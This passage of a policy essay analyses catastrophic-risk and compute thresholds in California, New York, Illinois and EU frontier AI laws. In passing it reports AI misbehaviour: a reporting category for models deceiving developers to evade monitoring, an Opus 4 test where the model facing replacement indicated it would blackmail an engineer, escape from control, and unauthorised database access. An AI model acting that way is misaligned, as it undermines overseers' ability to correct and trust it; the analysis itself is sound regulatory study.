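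According to the U.S. Treasury, the council was still working on the final text in July. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports that at its 29 September meeting the council voted on its budget and the previous meeting's minutes.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) has not designated a firm in over a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. FSOC's charter requires its designations committee to meet every quarter, but the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (2026) found that the committee had not met once in the five years it examined. FSOC explained that nobody had identified a company for the committee to consider.

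## California, New York and Illinois: fifty people or one billion dollars

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois cover a developer once its training compute passes a fixed figure, and no council has to designate it as dangerous first. The largest duties begin once its revenue reaches a set level. The definition of "catastrophic risk" determines much of what a developer must plan for and report. All three states set the harm threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Over about two years of drafting, the casualty threshold went from no number to 100 and then to 50, while the damage threshold doubled.

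### Two years of drafting

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, which used the term "critical harm". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) sets out the definition as it stood that June. It had four parts:

- the creation or use of a CBRN weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
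- autonomous conduct by a model that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it, with the same casualty and damage thresholds;
- other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity".

The bill put no number on "mass casualties", and American officials and scholars had used thresholds ranging from 25 to 1,000. The weapons clause also had no dollar threshold, so a dirty bomb that made a city centre unusable for years but killed few people could have qualified only under the catch-all for comparable harms.

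This vagueness would have mattered more in SB 1047 than it does in SB 53, because SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, but he wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He objected mainly to how the bill selected models, rather than to what it counted as harm.

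The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, passed in June 2025. It kept the term "critical harm" but defined it numerically, as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Both figures were in the bill when its sponsors introduced it that March.

In July 2025, Wiener's new bill, SB 53, had nearly the same thresholds under the name "catastrophic risk", so drafters in one state probably borrowed from those in the other. By 5 September the bill's casualty figure had fallen to 50. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

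| Text | Deaths and serious injuries | Damage | Can related events count together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million | Yes, for attacks on infrastructure |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Not stated |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Yes, within one "scheme, or course of conduct" |
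| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Only within a "single incident" |

New York then adopted California's definition. According to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and its amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original text and replaced it with California's wording, with enforcement from January 2027. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after signing, so its 100-person definition seems to have been in force for about a week.

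Illinois followed California and New York on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of the other two states.

### What the figures imply

There is little official explanation for the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. SB 53 opens with 16 findings, none of which explains either number, and the RAISE Act as passed had no findings. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis of SB 53 begins by listing 13 changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents. The reduction from 100 people to 50 is not among them, which makes sense because a lower threshold broadens the definition. It may have been a concession to supporters,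 who were losing on almost everything else.

If 50 casualties are as bad as $1 billion in damage, each casualty is equivalent to $20 million in damage. American agencies use a similar figure, the "value of a statistical life", to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. It is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 was $13.7 million. At that value, 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, and together they would prevent one expected death.

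At the official figure of $13.7 million a life, 50 deaths are equivalent to about $685 million, and it takes 73 deaths to reach $1 billion. When California's legislators lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50, they raised the implied value of a casualty from $10 million, somewhat below the official figure, to $20 million, well above it.

That comparison assumes everyone dies. SB 53 gives serious injuries the same weight as deaths, but the Transportation Department values an injury it classes as "serious" at roughly a tenth of a death. Fifty such injuries come to about $72 million, so property damage has to be nearly 14 times as costly as the injuries before it counts as a catastrophe. A legislature may reasonably decide that hurting 51 people is worse than the dollar value of their injuries suggests, since owners can insure a warehouse and rebuild it.

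Inflation will change the ratio even if legislators don't amend the laws. At 3 percent a year, $1 billion will be worth about $744 million in today's money after ten years, which lowers the implied value of a casualty to about $15 million. If the Transportation Department's figure grows at that rate, it will reach $20 million in about 13 years, and the two thresholds would then coincidentally match official practice, at least for deaths.

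### The definition, phrase by phrase

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk requires both a harm and a kind of conduct. Leaving out the exclusions, its structure is:

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic AI harm by both its scale and its cause. The harm must include more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve an AI system giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control.

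The Assembly committee's synopsis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", which omits the injuries and the conduct. The definition requires one of three kinds of conduct, so an accident that involves none of them falls outside it, however many people die.

The definition covers a "foreseeable and material risk," so it can be met before anyone is hurt. In accident law, courts usually decide whether harm was foreseeable by asking whether a careful person would have expected that general kind of harm. "Material" is harder to define. In securities law, information is material if it is important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decision, but there is no obvious equivalent of the investor here.

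The catastrophic risk must come from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model by its developer. "Storage" covers a company that guards its model's weights poorly, and "use" covers a model that is not on sale and that only the company's own staff can reach.

New York's original test was much harder to meet when a person directly caused the harm. The developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, the person's conduct had to be foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and the developer had to have been able to prevent or reduce the harm by reasonable means. A terrorist attack is hardly ever a probable consequence of releasing a chatbot, even if the chatbot helped the attacker. New York dropped this test when it adopted California's wording, "materially contribute". The amendment therefore broadened the definition in this respect and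 also halved the casualty threshold.

SB 53 refers to "serious injury" in its definition of catastrophic risk, "bodily injury" in its reporting rules, and "serious physical injury" in its rule on emergencies. Courts usually presume that a legislature uses different words to mean different things. The absence of "bodily" and "physical" from the definition is therefore probably the best argument for counting severe psychiatric illness toward the 50-person threshold.

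The law covers "damage to, or loss of, property", whether tangible or intangible, so destroyed data and stolen trade secrets can count. The drafters excluded lost share value because shares are also intangible property. Without the exclusion, a model failure that cut a $3 trillion company's market value by 1 percent would have counted as a $30 billion loss.

It is less clear whether lost income counts as loss of property. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and the insurer Parametrix estimated that it cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. Most of that loss came from interrupted business. If a model caused a similar outage through a cyberattack, a court would have to decide whether an airline that cancelled flights for three days had lost "property". The July 2025 draft of SB 53 referred to damage to "rights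 in money or property", which would have given the airline a slightly better argument.

The drafting history of the phrase "single incident" in SB 53 weakens the case for adding up the damage from related attacks. The July draft also covered a single scheme or course of conduct, but legislators deleted both. A developer could argue that they deliberately excluded a campaign of 100 linked attacks causing $20 million of damage each. The best reply is that courts must construe the law "liberally" to serve its purposes, and that one campaign run by one model is naturally a single incident. The developer seems to have the stronger argument.

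The weapons clause covers help with creating or releasing a weapon. It doesn't mention help with choosing a target, so a court would have to decide whether planning an attack is part of releasing a weapon.

The clause on attacks and crimes applies only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". It therefore does not cover a hack in which a criminal directs the model through each step, although the July draft had included models that only assisted in a cyberattack. A careless company could also argue that the clause does not apply because its staff were supervising the model during the attack and failed to stop it.

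Apart from cyberattacks, the SB 53 clause covers only murder, assault, extortion and theft. If an unsupervised model ran a chemical plant with gross negligence and 60 people died, a human who did the same might be guilty of involuntary manslaughter, which isn't on the list. New York's original definition would have covered this kind of conduct, because it included any state crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. However, its threshold of 100 casualties would have excluded an accident that killed only 60. Murder depends on the killer's state of mind, and SB 1047 addressed this by referring to a human "with the requisite mental state". SB 53 has no such phrase, so a court may have to decide which mental state to assume.

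The clause on escape does not require a crime. It covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user if this could foreseeably lead to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

One of the three exclusions lets developers disregard risks from information that is publicly available in "substantially similar form". If a model assembles steps scattered through 40 chemistry papers into a single working recipe for a nerve agent, the form is arguably quite different, and the exclusion would not apply. The exclusion also covers only information, so it does not apply when a model orders the ingredients.

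The government exclusion covers only lawful federal activity, so it does not exempt a state police force or an allied army. The last exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It is redundant because the main definition already requires a material contribution, but it may have reassured companies whose models run inside other firms' products.

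### What a developer has to report

Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state. All four were in the July 2025 draft, but amendments narrowed the definitions of three.

| Incident | July 2025 draft | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or copies out the model's weights without authorisation | No injury needed | Must result in death or bodily injury |
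| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm needed | Harm needed |
| The developer loses control of the model | Death, bodily injury or property damage needed | Must cause death or bodily injury |
| The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | No injury needed | No injury needed, but must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

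Theft of weights or loss of control is reportable if it causes even one minor injury, like the burned thumb in the *Bond* case. The 50-person threshold does not apply. But property damage alone no longer makes either reportable. If a model escaped its developer's control and wiped $900 million of data without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer.

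The category for a materialised catastrophic risk can be read in two ways. Suppose a model releases a toxic gas that could easily have killed 200 people, but the wind changes and ten die. On a narrow reading, no catastrophic risk has materialised, because fewer than 51 people were hurt. On a broad reading, the developer must report the deaths, because they resulted from a risk that was catastrophic before the wind changed. The broad reading better suits a law meant to provide early warning.

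The definition of "catastrophic risk" covers only foreseeable risks, so a disaster that nobody could have foreseen may not be reportable as one, even if 500 people die. It would still be reportable as a loss of control if the model had escaped its developer's control. Otherwise, the law could exempt the most surprising accidents from reporting, although officials most need to hear about those.

The deception category is the only one that can provide a warning before harm occurs, but its exception for tests excludes much of the evidence that legislators had. In its September analysis, the Assembly committee described an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing replacement, indicated that it would blackmail an engineer. A developer would not have to report that result, because researchers had set up the situation to see what the model would do. The exception is still sensible,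 because companies run such tests constantly and some might run fewer if they had to report every bad result to the state.

New York gave up more of its reporting requirements than California did. As passed, the RAISE Act required developers to report any theft of weights, critical failure of safety controls, unauthorised use or unrequested autonomous behaviour within 72 hours if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. S. 8828 replaced that list with California's four categories, so developers now have fewer warning signs to report, even though the casualty threshold was halved.

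### What still differs between the states

California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it. New York gives 72 hours, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. So does the engrossed version (the text as amended in its first chamber) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

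When the reporting period starts may matter as much as how long it lasts. In New York and Illinois, it can start once the developer knows enough to have a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened. A developer in California can more easily argue that it has not discovered an incident until it has traced an injury to its model, which could take months. All three states shorten the period to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

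New York and Illinois also have a better way to correct the harm threshold. California's yearly review covers only the terms that determine which models and companies the law applies to. In New York, an office within the Department of Financial Services must produce an annual report from 2028 that includes any "recommended updates" to the law. Illinois's emergency agency has a similar task from 2029 under the engrossed bill. Either could propose raising the $1 billion figure with inflation or lowering the threshold of 50 people to 20, but only the state's legislature could make the change.

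Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. From 2028, an independent auditor must check each year whether a large developer has complied with the law's section on published safety plans. Those plans include the developer's own thresholds for deciding when a model could pose a catastrophic risk, so the auditor will see how the developer interprets "catastrophic risk".

California's and New York's laws both exclude lost share value, in almost the same words. The New York State Senate's *Loss of equity* (2026) sets out New York's exclusion in a section of its own.

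A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a maximum penalty of $1 million in California. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents in both states, but the penalty clauses apply only to large developers. A developer with $400 million in revenue that hid an incident would therefore break the law but not face these fines.

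### Too vague, too high or too narrow

Industry groups fought both of Wiener's bills. The Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 outright, while TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it. The complaint that the harm definition was too vague was strongest against SB 1047, which gave no number of casualties and included a catch-all for other grave harms. In 2024 the Assembly committee replied that the requirements were "not onerous" and that the bill prohibited using models only in extreme cases. This reply addressed the burden on companies but did not explain how they could tell which cases were extreme.

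SB 53 improved the definition by adding a numerical threshold, dropping the catch-all and replacing broad groups of felonies with a short list of crimes. It still uses vague words, such as "material" and "meaningful", but these cause fewer problems in a law that mostly requires companies to publish and follow their own plans than they would in a ban on releasing models.

Critics who want earlier warnings think the threshold is too high. Gomez and colleagues object, convincingly, that developers mostly report only after confirmed harm, but lowering the threshold from 50 people to 10 would barely change that. The threshold doesn't directly affect reports of stolen weights or lost control, which are required only if someone is injured. Restoring the July 2025 wording for those two categories would address the objection far more effectively.

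The definition also covers few kinds of harm. The committee's analyses of SB 53 discuss AI propaganda, manipulation and the concentration of power in a few companies at length, and warn that mass persuasion by chatbots could undermine democratic institutions. None of this can count as a catastrophic risk by itself, however many people it affects. In the bill's findings, the legislature singles out hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and calls for "targeted interventions" that balance benefits against risks. A law covering every serious harm from AI would be much harder to apply, and probably much harder to pass. These reasons partly justify the narrow definition, but they don't explain why legislators left out cases where a model negligently kills 60 people.

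The Carnegie study *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, is mostly about making the existing law work. It argues that California's early choices will shape how the state manages AI risk for years, and concludes that the state will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Gomez and colleagues raise the same problem more directly. The study notes that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and consequential. Under SB 53, a developer has to report such an intrusion only if it also fits one of the four categories.

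The study's contributors know the law well but are not independent of it. One member of its writing group now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The law regulates both companies.

California could close some of the gap without new legislation. Members of the public can also report incidents, and the Office of Emergency Services may review these reports. The office designs the reporting form, so it could invite developers to report near misses voluntarily, although it could not fine them for not doing so. Confidentiality makes it harder to clarify the definition over time. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the office publishes only anonymised, aggregated information about them, in an annual report first due by 1 January 2027. If one company decides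 that ten deaths can be a materialised catastrophic risk and another decides that they cannot, outsiders may never learn of the disagreement.

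## The training compute threshold and the models it leaves out

Under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, only a frontier model can pose a catastrophic risk. All four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 also involve a frontier model. If a smaller model gave a terrorist expert help with a nerve agent and 500 people died, its developer would not have to report it under SB 53. The rest of the definition therefore applies only if the model's training run was large enough. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its models from that year fall below the threshold.

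### What counts towards 10^26

The 10^26 threshold is measured in "integer or floating-point operations", which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The figure and the wording come from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Under SB 53, as reproduced by CounselStack, a model's training compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) or other material modification. A developer that spends 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has a frontier model, because the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the 10^26 threshold. The vetoed SB 1047 treated some fine-tuning separately. In the version in ETO's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a fine-tuned copy of a covered model counted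 as a covered model itself only if the fine-tuning passed its own compute threshold and cost more than $10 million.

A start-up that downloads someone else's frontier model and adjusts it slightly does not become a frontier developer, because the definition requires a person to have used, or to intend to use, the threshold amount of computing power. The word "intends" also means that a developer is covered from the start of a large enough training run.

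A frontier developer's duties then depend on whether its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only developers above that figure have to publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The others have to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators raised the revenue figure from $100 million to address opponents' concerns. The test exempts small businesses from these extra duties, along with any laboratory that has billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell, however large its models are.

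### Anthropic's disclosure

The same committee analysis explained that progress in AI "owes mostly to 'scaling'", so the most advanced models generally use the most computation. It cited a projection that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times as much as models did in 2023. If growth in computation were the only factor, a fixed threshold would cover more models every year.

By contrast, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that much of the recent growth in capabilities had come from better algorithms, according to iFeng's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that Anthropic later clarified that its figures include reinforcement learning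 and other training after the original run, which SB 53 also counts.

Outsiders had overestimated the training compute. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters a model uses at a time and by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, had guessed that some of Anthropic's Opus models used 650 billion parameters at a time and 120 training tokens per parameter, which comes to about 3 × 10^26 operations, or three times the legal threshold. After the disclosure, Nesov lowered the guess to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or about 7 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold.

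SB 53 can still apply to Anthropic, because a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and "most" allows for several such models. Nesov reads the statement as consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more compute than the threshold. But the law's duties apply model by model. It requires a safety framework for frontier models and a transparency report for each new one. It requires neither for a Claude model below the threshold, and only encourages developers to report incidents involving such a model.

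The disclosure also doesn't show how many OpenAI or Google models are below the threshold. According to iFeng, McCandlish said that Anthropic has no access to other developers' figures but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. McCandlish also said that Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026, McCandlish said, it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models, the level above which the EU already presumes systemic risk. McCandlish acknowledged that the lower figure might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

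David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, opposes a threshold of 10^25 operations. In October, when Anthropic's draft federal bill used that figure, Sacks warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that 10^25 was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure four days later made that comparison look badly out of date, since some leading models had used less than a tenth of 10^27. Sacks has a better point about start-ups, because more of them will be able to afford 10^25 operations as chips improve. A revenue test like the one in SB 53 would solve most of that problem.

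Nobody outside the companies can easily check who is obeying the existing law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", as Mission Local reported. She did not blame the compute threshold, but secret compute figures make the question hard to settle. A transparency report has to give a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but the committee's list of required contents does not include training compute. If a model has no report, an outsider can't tell whether its developer broke the law or the model fell below the compute threshold.

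### Efficiency and drift

The threshold drifts because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests, and used the scale to estimate how fast algorithms improve. Their estimate was about sixfold a year. If a given ability takes 10^26 operations today, then after *t* years it takes

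10^26 ÷ 6^*t*

operations. That is about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. A developer could then build a model with the same abilities as one just above today's threshold while using less than 3 percent of the computation, and the model would be nowhere near the legal definition.

The formula also shows how long a lower threshold would help. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls tenfold in about 15 months, so lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 offsets about 15 months of progress. At threefold a year, which is closer to some earlier estimates, it offsets about 25 months.

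These figures could be too pessimistic. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, one technique makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. A sixfold gain measured on the largest runs may therefore be smaller on smaller runs, in which case the two-year figure of 2.8 × 10^24 operations would be too low. However, McCandlish expects progress may speed up as AI takes over more of the research into algorithms.

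The arithmetic applies to a fixed level of ability, so it doesn't mean that the newest models will get smaller. A developer can use the saved compute to train a more capable model instead. If legislators mainly care about what the most advanced models can newly do, a threshold near the largest training runs can still work tolerably well. It works much worse for a particular danger, such as expert help with making a pathogen, because that ability spreads every year to models trained with less compute by more developers.

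### Ways around the threshold

There is no public evidence that a developer has arranged its training to stay below 10^26, but this is weak reassurance because AI companies mostly keep their compute figures secret. Economists could see banks clustering just below $10 billion in assets because banks publish those figures. Several ordinary practices would have the same effect as deliberately avoiding the threshold, whatever the motive.

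| Method | Does SB 53 count the computation? | Observed or only argued |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting one model's training into stages | Yes | Training in stages is normal; splitting to avoid the law is only argued |
| Distillation (training a small model on a large one's answers) | Probably not the large model's share | The practice is observed; avoidance is only argued |
| Using more computation to answer each question | No | The practice is observed; avoidance is only argued |
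| Counting operations favourably in private | Unclear | Secrecy is observed; miscounting is only argued |

Splitting one model's training into stages is the easiest workaround to address, because the Act adds up the compute from all the stages. A developer could have more success by training five specialist models separately, with 3 × 10^25 operations each, and selling them as one product that sends each question to the right specialist. The developer would have used 1.5 × 10^26 operations in total without necessarily having a frontier model. A court might treat the product as one model, but the definition includes no test for when several models count as one.

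Distillation is a more serious gap. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a set of small models that it had trained on the answers of its much larger R1 model. Under SB 53, a small model made this way is a new foundation model rather than a modification of the large one, so the compute used to train the large model probably doesn't count towards the small model's total. If the large model was above the threshold, the company that built it would still be a frontier developer, but a competitor that distilled it would not be.

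Developers can also shift computation from training to inference, when a model answers questions. OpenAI's o1 model showed in 2024 that a model can solve harder problems if it reasons for longer before it answers. The Act counts only training compute, so it could leave out a modest model that, given an hour to reason, is more dangerous than a frontier model that answers at once. Training and inference are harder to separate in reinforcement learning, because the model generates a huge number of practice answers during training. The words "computing for" reinforcement learning seem to include the computation used for those answers. But a developer that uses one model to write practice material and later trains another on it has a decent argument that writing the material was not training.

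The Act doesn't specify whether failed runs, restarts and small experiments count toward the threshold, so a developer near the threshold has to decide. A company at 9.5 × 10^25 operations has an obvious reason to leave them out, and it doesn't have to publish the calculation.

### The case for compute

Despite these problems, a compute threshold has practical advantages over the alternatives. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts. A cluster of 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, does 10^19 operations a second and reaches 10^26 in about 116 days. An inspector could easily check the total from the number of chips and the dates of the run, without having to understand the model.

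The threshold also exempts most companies. A training run at the threshold would cost about $139 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. A hospital that fine-tunes a small model or a university that trains one for research can tell that it is exempt without asking a lawyer. This is the usual argument for a rule over a standard, and it is strongest for the many businesses far below the threshold.

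The argument gets weaker as algorithms improve, because low training compute stops being good evidence of low ability. backslashN worries that the same change will undermine proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous abilities turn out to need. That seems right, and it seems to apply to state law too. A threshold can miss most new models and still catch the most dangerous ones, but nobody can confirm that from a count of operations.

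### Four alternatives

The most direct alternative is to test what a model can do. McCandlish wants regulation to consider capabilities and how much AI speeds up research, as well as the size of a single training run. A capability test would cover a small but capable model and exempt a large but weak one. But a developer learns the result only after at least some of the training, and the result depends on which tests are used and how hard the testers try. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by the evaluation group METR, reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. A single overall score can also mislead, since a model with a middling score could still be exceptionally good at hacking. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall score predicted on a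 coding test, and several did worse on one involving images.

Pretraining loss is a more precise measure. It shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies pace development using common limits based partly on loss. A limit on loss would account for more efficient algorithms, which let developers train more capable models within a fixed compute limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different capabilities. Loss also depends on the text the model has to predict, so a law would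 have to specify the text and keep developers from training on it. Pachocki and Kaplan were discussing limits that companies would adopt themselves, and a company might be less candid about its loss if the number triggered legal duties.

A law could instead set a threshold for research spending. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists more than $500 million a year of AI research and development among its tests for covering a company. Its other tests include a valuation above $10 billion, more than 500 AI staff and the 10^26 operations threshold. A spending test would cover a rich laboratory with no sales, and a company can't lower its spending figure by finding a better algorithm. But accountants have some freedom in what they call research, and a carmaker working on self-driving software might spend $500 million without building anything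 like a frontier model. The initiative has a separate requirement about the capabilities of a company's systems, which could exclude the carmaker but brings back the difficulty of testing capabilities.

Lastly, an official could designate particular models or companies. The official could consider any relevant factor, including distillation and inference, and companies would have no fixed threshold to stay under. But the MetLife case suggests that a company might sue, that the official may have to prove how likely a disaster is, and that the process could take longer than a model stays on the market.

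A law could keep the compute threshold and also cover any model that matches its developer's own frontier models on tests the developer already runs. Developers couldn't know before training whether a model would meet this second criterion, but they would find it hard to keep most of the models Anthropic described outside the law.

### The annual review

California has a procedure for updating the threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must consider how the technology has developed and recommend whether and how to change the terms that set the law's scope.

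The department can recommend a threshold of 10^25, a capability test or any other standard, but only the Legislature can adopt it. By contrast, SB 1047 would have indexed its dollar amounts to inflation, and the ballot initiative would let a commission adjust its compute threshold.

The department is also inclined towards compute because its instructions favour terms that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. A capability test, almost by definition, can't be applied before training. A compute threshold can, but at the moment it is hard for outsiders to verify, since the Act gives the department no power to demand the companies' training records. Before Anthropic's disclosure, the department would have had to rely on estimates like Nesov's.

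A yearly review is also slow compared with the fall in the compute needed for a given ability. California laws normally take effect on the 1 January after they pass, so a change passed in 2027 would begin in 2028. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, an ability that took 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 would by then take less than 2 × 10^24, which is below even a threshold of 10^25.

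Change may come faster through a separate review of California's AI safety laws, which the state's Government Operations Agency wrote with advice from four outside experts and published in November 2026. The review recommends wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and release, and a power to order dangerous models shut down, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the review, and believed they could pass within months, as KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reports.

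The November review also calls for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, those standards would cover Claude models of every size, but also the start-ups that legislators wrote the compute and revenue tests to protect.

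## The European Union: systemic risk and serious incidents

The European Union's AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' figure, so it can cover Claude models that fall below California's threshold. The Act is much less exact about harm than the state laws are. Its definition of "systemic risk", the term it uses for the gravest dangers, includes no number of deaths or sum of money. Companies must report "serious incidents", which the Act defines separately, and a single death can qualify as one.

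The Act's duties for general-purpose AI models began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them through its AI Office. The Commission can fine providers, the companies that develop these models and put them on the market, up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The definition, clause by clause

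The definition is in Article 3(65) of the Act, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 3*. It has four requirements.

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so whether a model has them depends partly on what other developers have released.

The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". Philipp Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) discuss two readings of this phrase in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. EU legislators passed the Act under their power to regulate the internal market, so a court could read the phrase as covering only economic effects. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh prefer a broader reading, in which the market includes the rights that EU law builds into it. A chatbot that swung an election might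 barely affect trade, in which case it would count only under the broader reading.

That impact must come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society in general. Read literally, a popular, harmless model could satisfy this part through reach alone, but some harm must still be possible because the Act defines "risk" as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. This definition resembles the expected-harm measure in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, except that the Act sets no numerical threshold. The harms it covers are far broader than the deaths, injuries and property damage in California's law, and can include mass discrimination and propaganda.

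Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model to the products that other companies build on it. A flaw that made 300 medical apps give the same bad advice would clearly meet this condition. A terrorist getting a nerve agent recipe directly from a chatbot fits less well, because the harm would not pass through another company's product. But the official guidance for providers lists chemical weapons among the main systemic risks, so its drafters can't have read the clause that strictly.

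The word "specific" causes the most trouble. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh consider three ways to read it:

- Only the most advanced models pose this kind of risk. Very little would qualify, since older models can also help with hacking or disinformation.
- The most advanced models pose a significantly higher level of the risk, for example because they give a would-be attacker much more help with a pathogen.
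- The risk comes from an ability that the most advanced models have, even if weaker models have it too. This would include ordinary text generation, and with it false statements and discrimination.

The paper favors a more open definition but concludes that the middle reading prevails, partly because the Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as particular to the most advanced models. On that reading, systemic risk is a kind of marginal risk measured against weaker models, so a severe danger that is about the same in old and new models does not count.

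A numerical threshold for harm would not settle these questions, but companies would at least know how much harm legislators had in mind. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act builds uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it, and makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category.

### How a model comes under the duties

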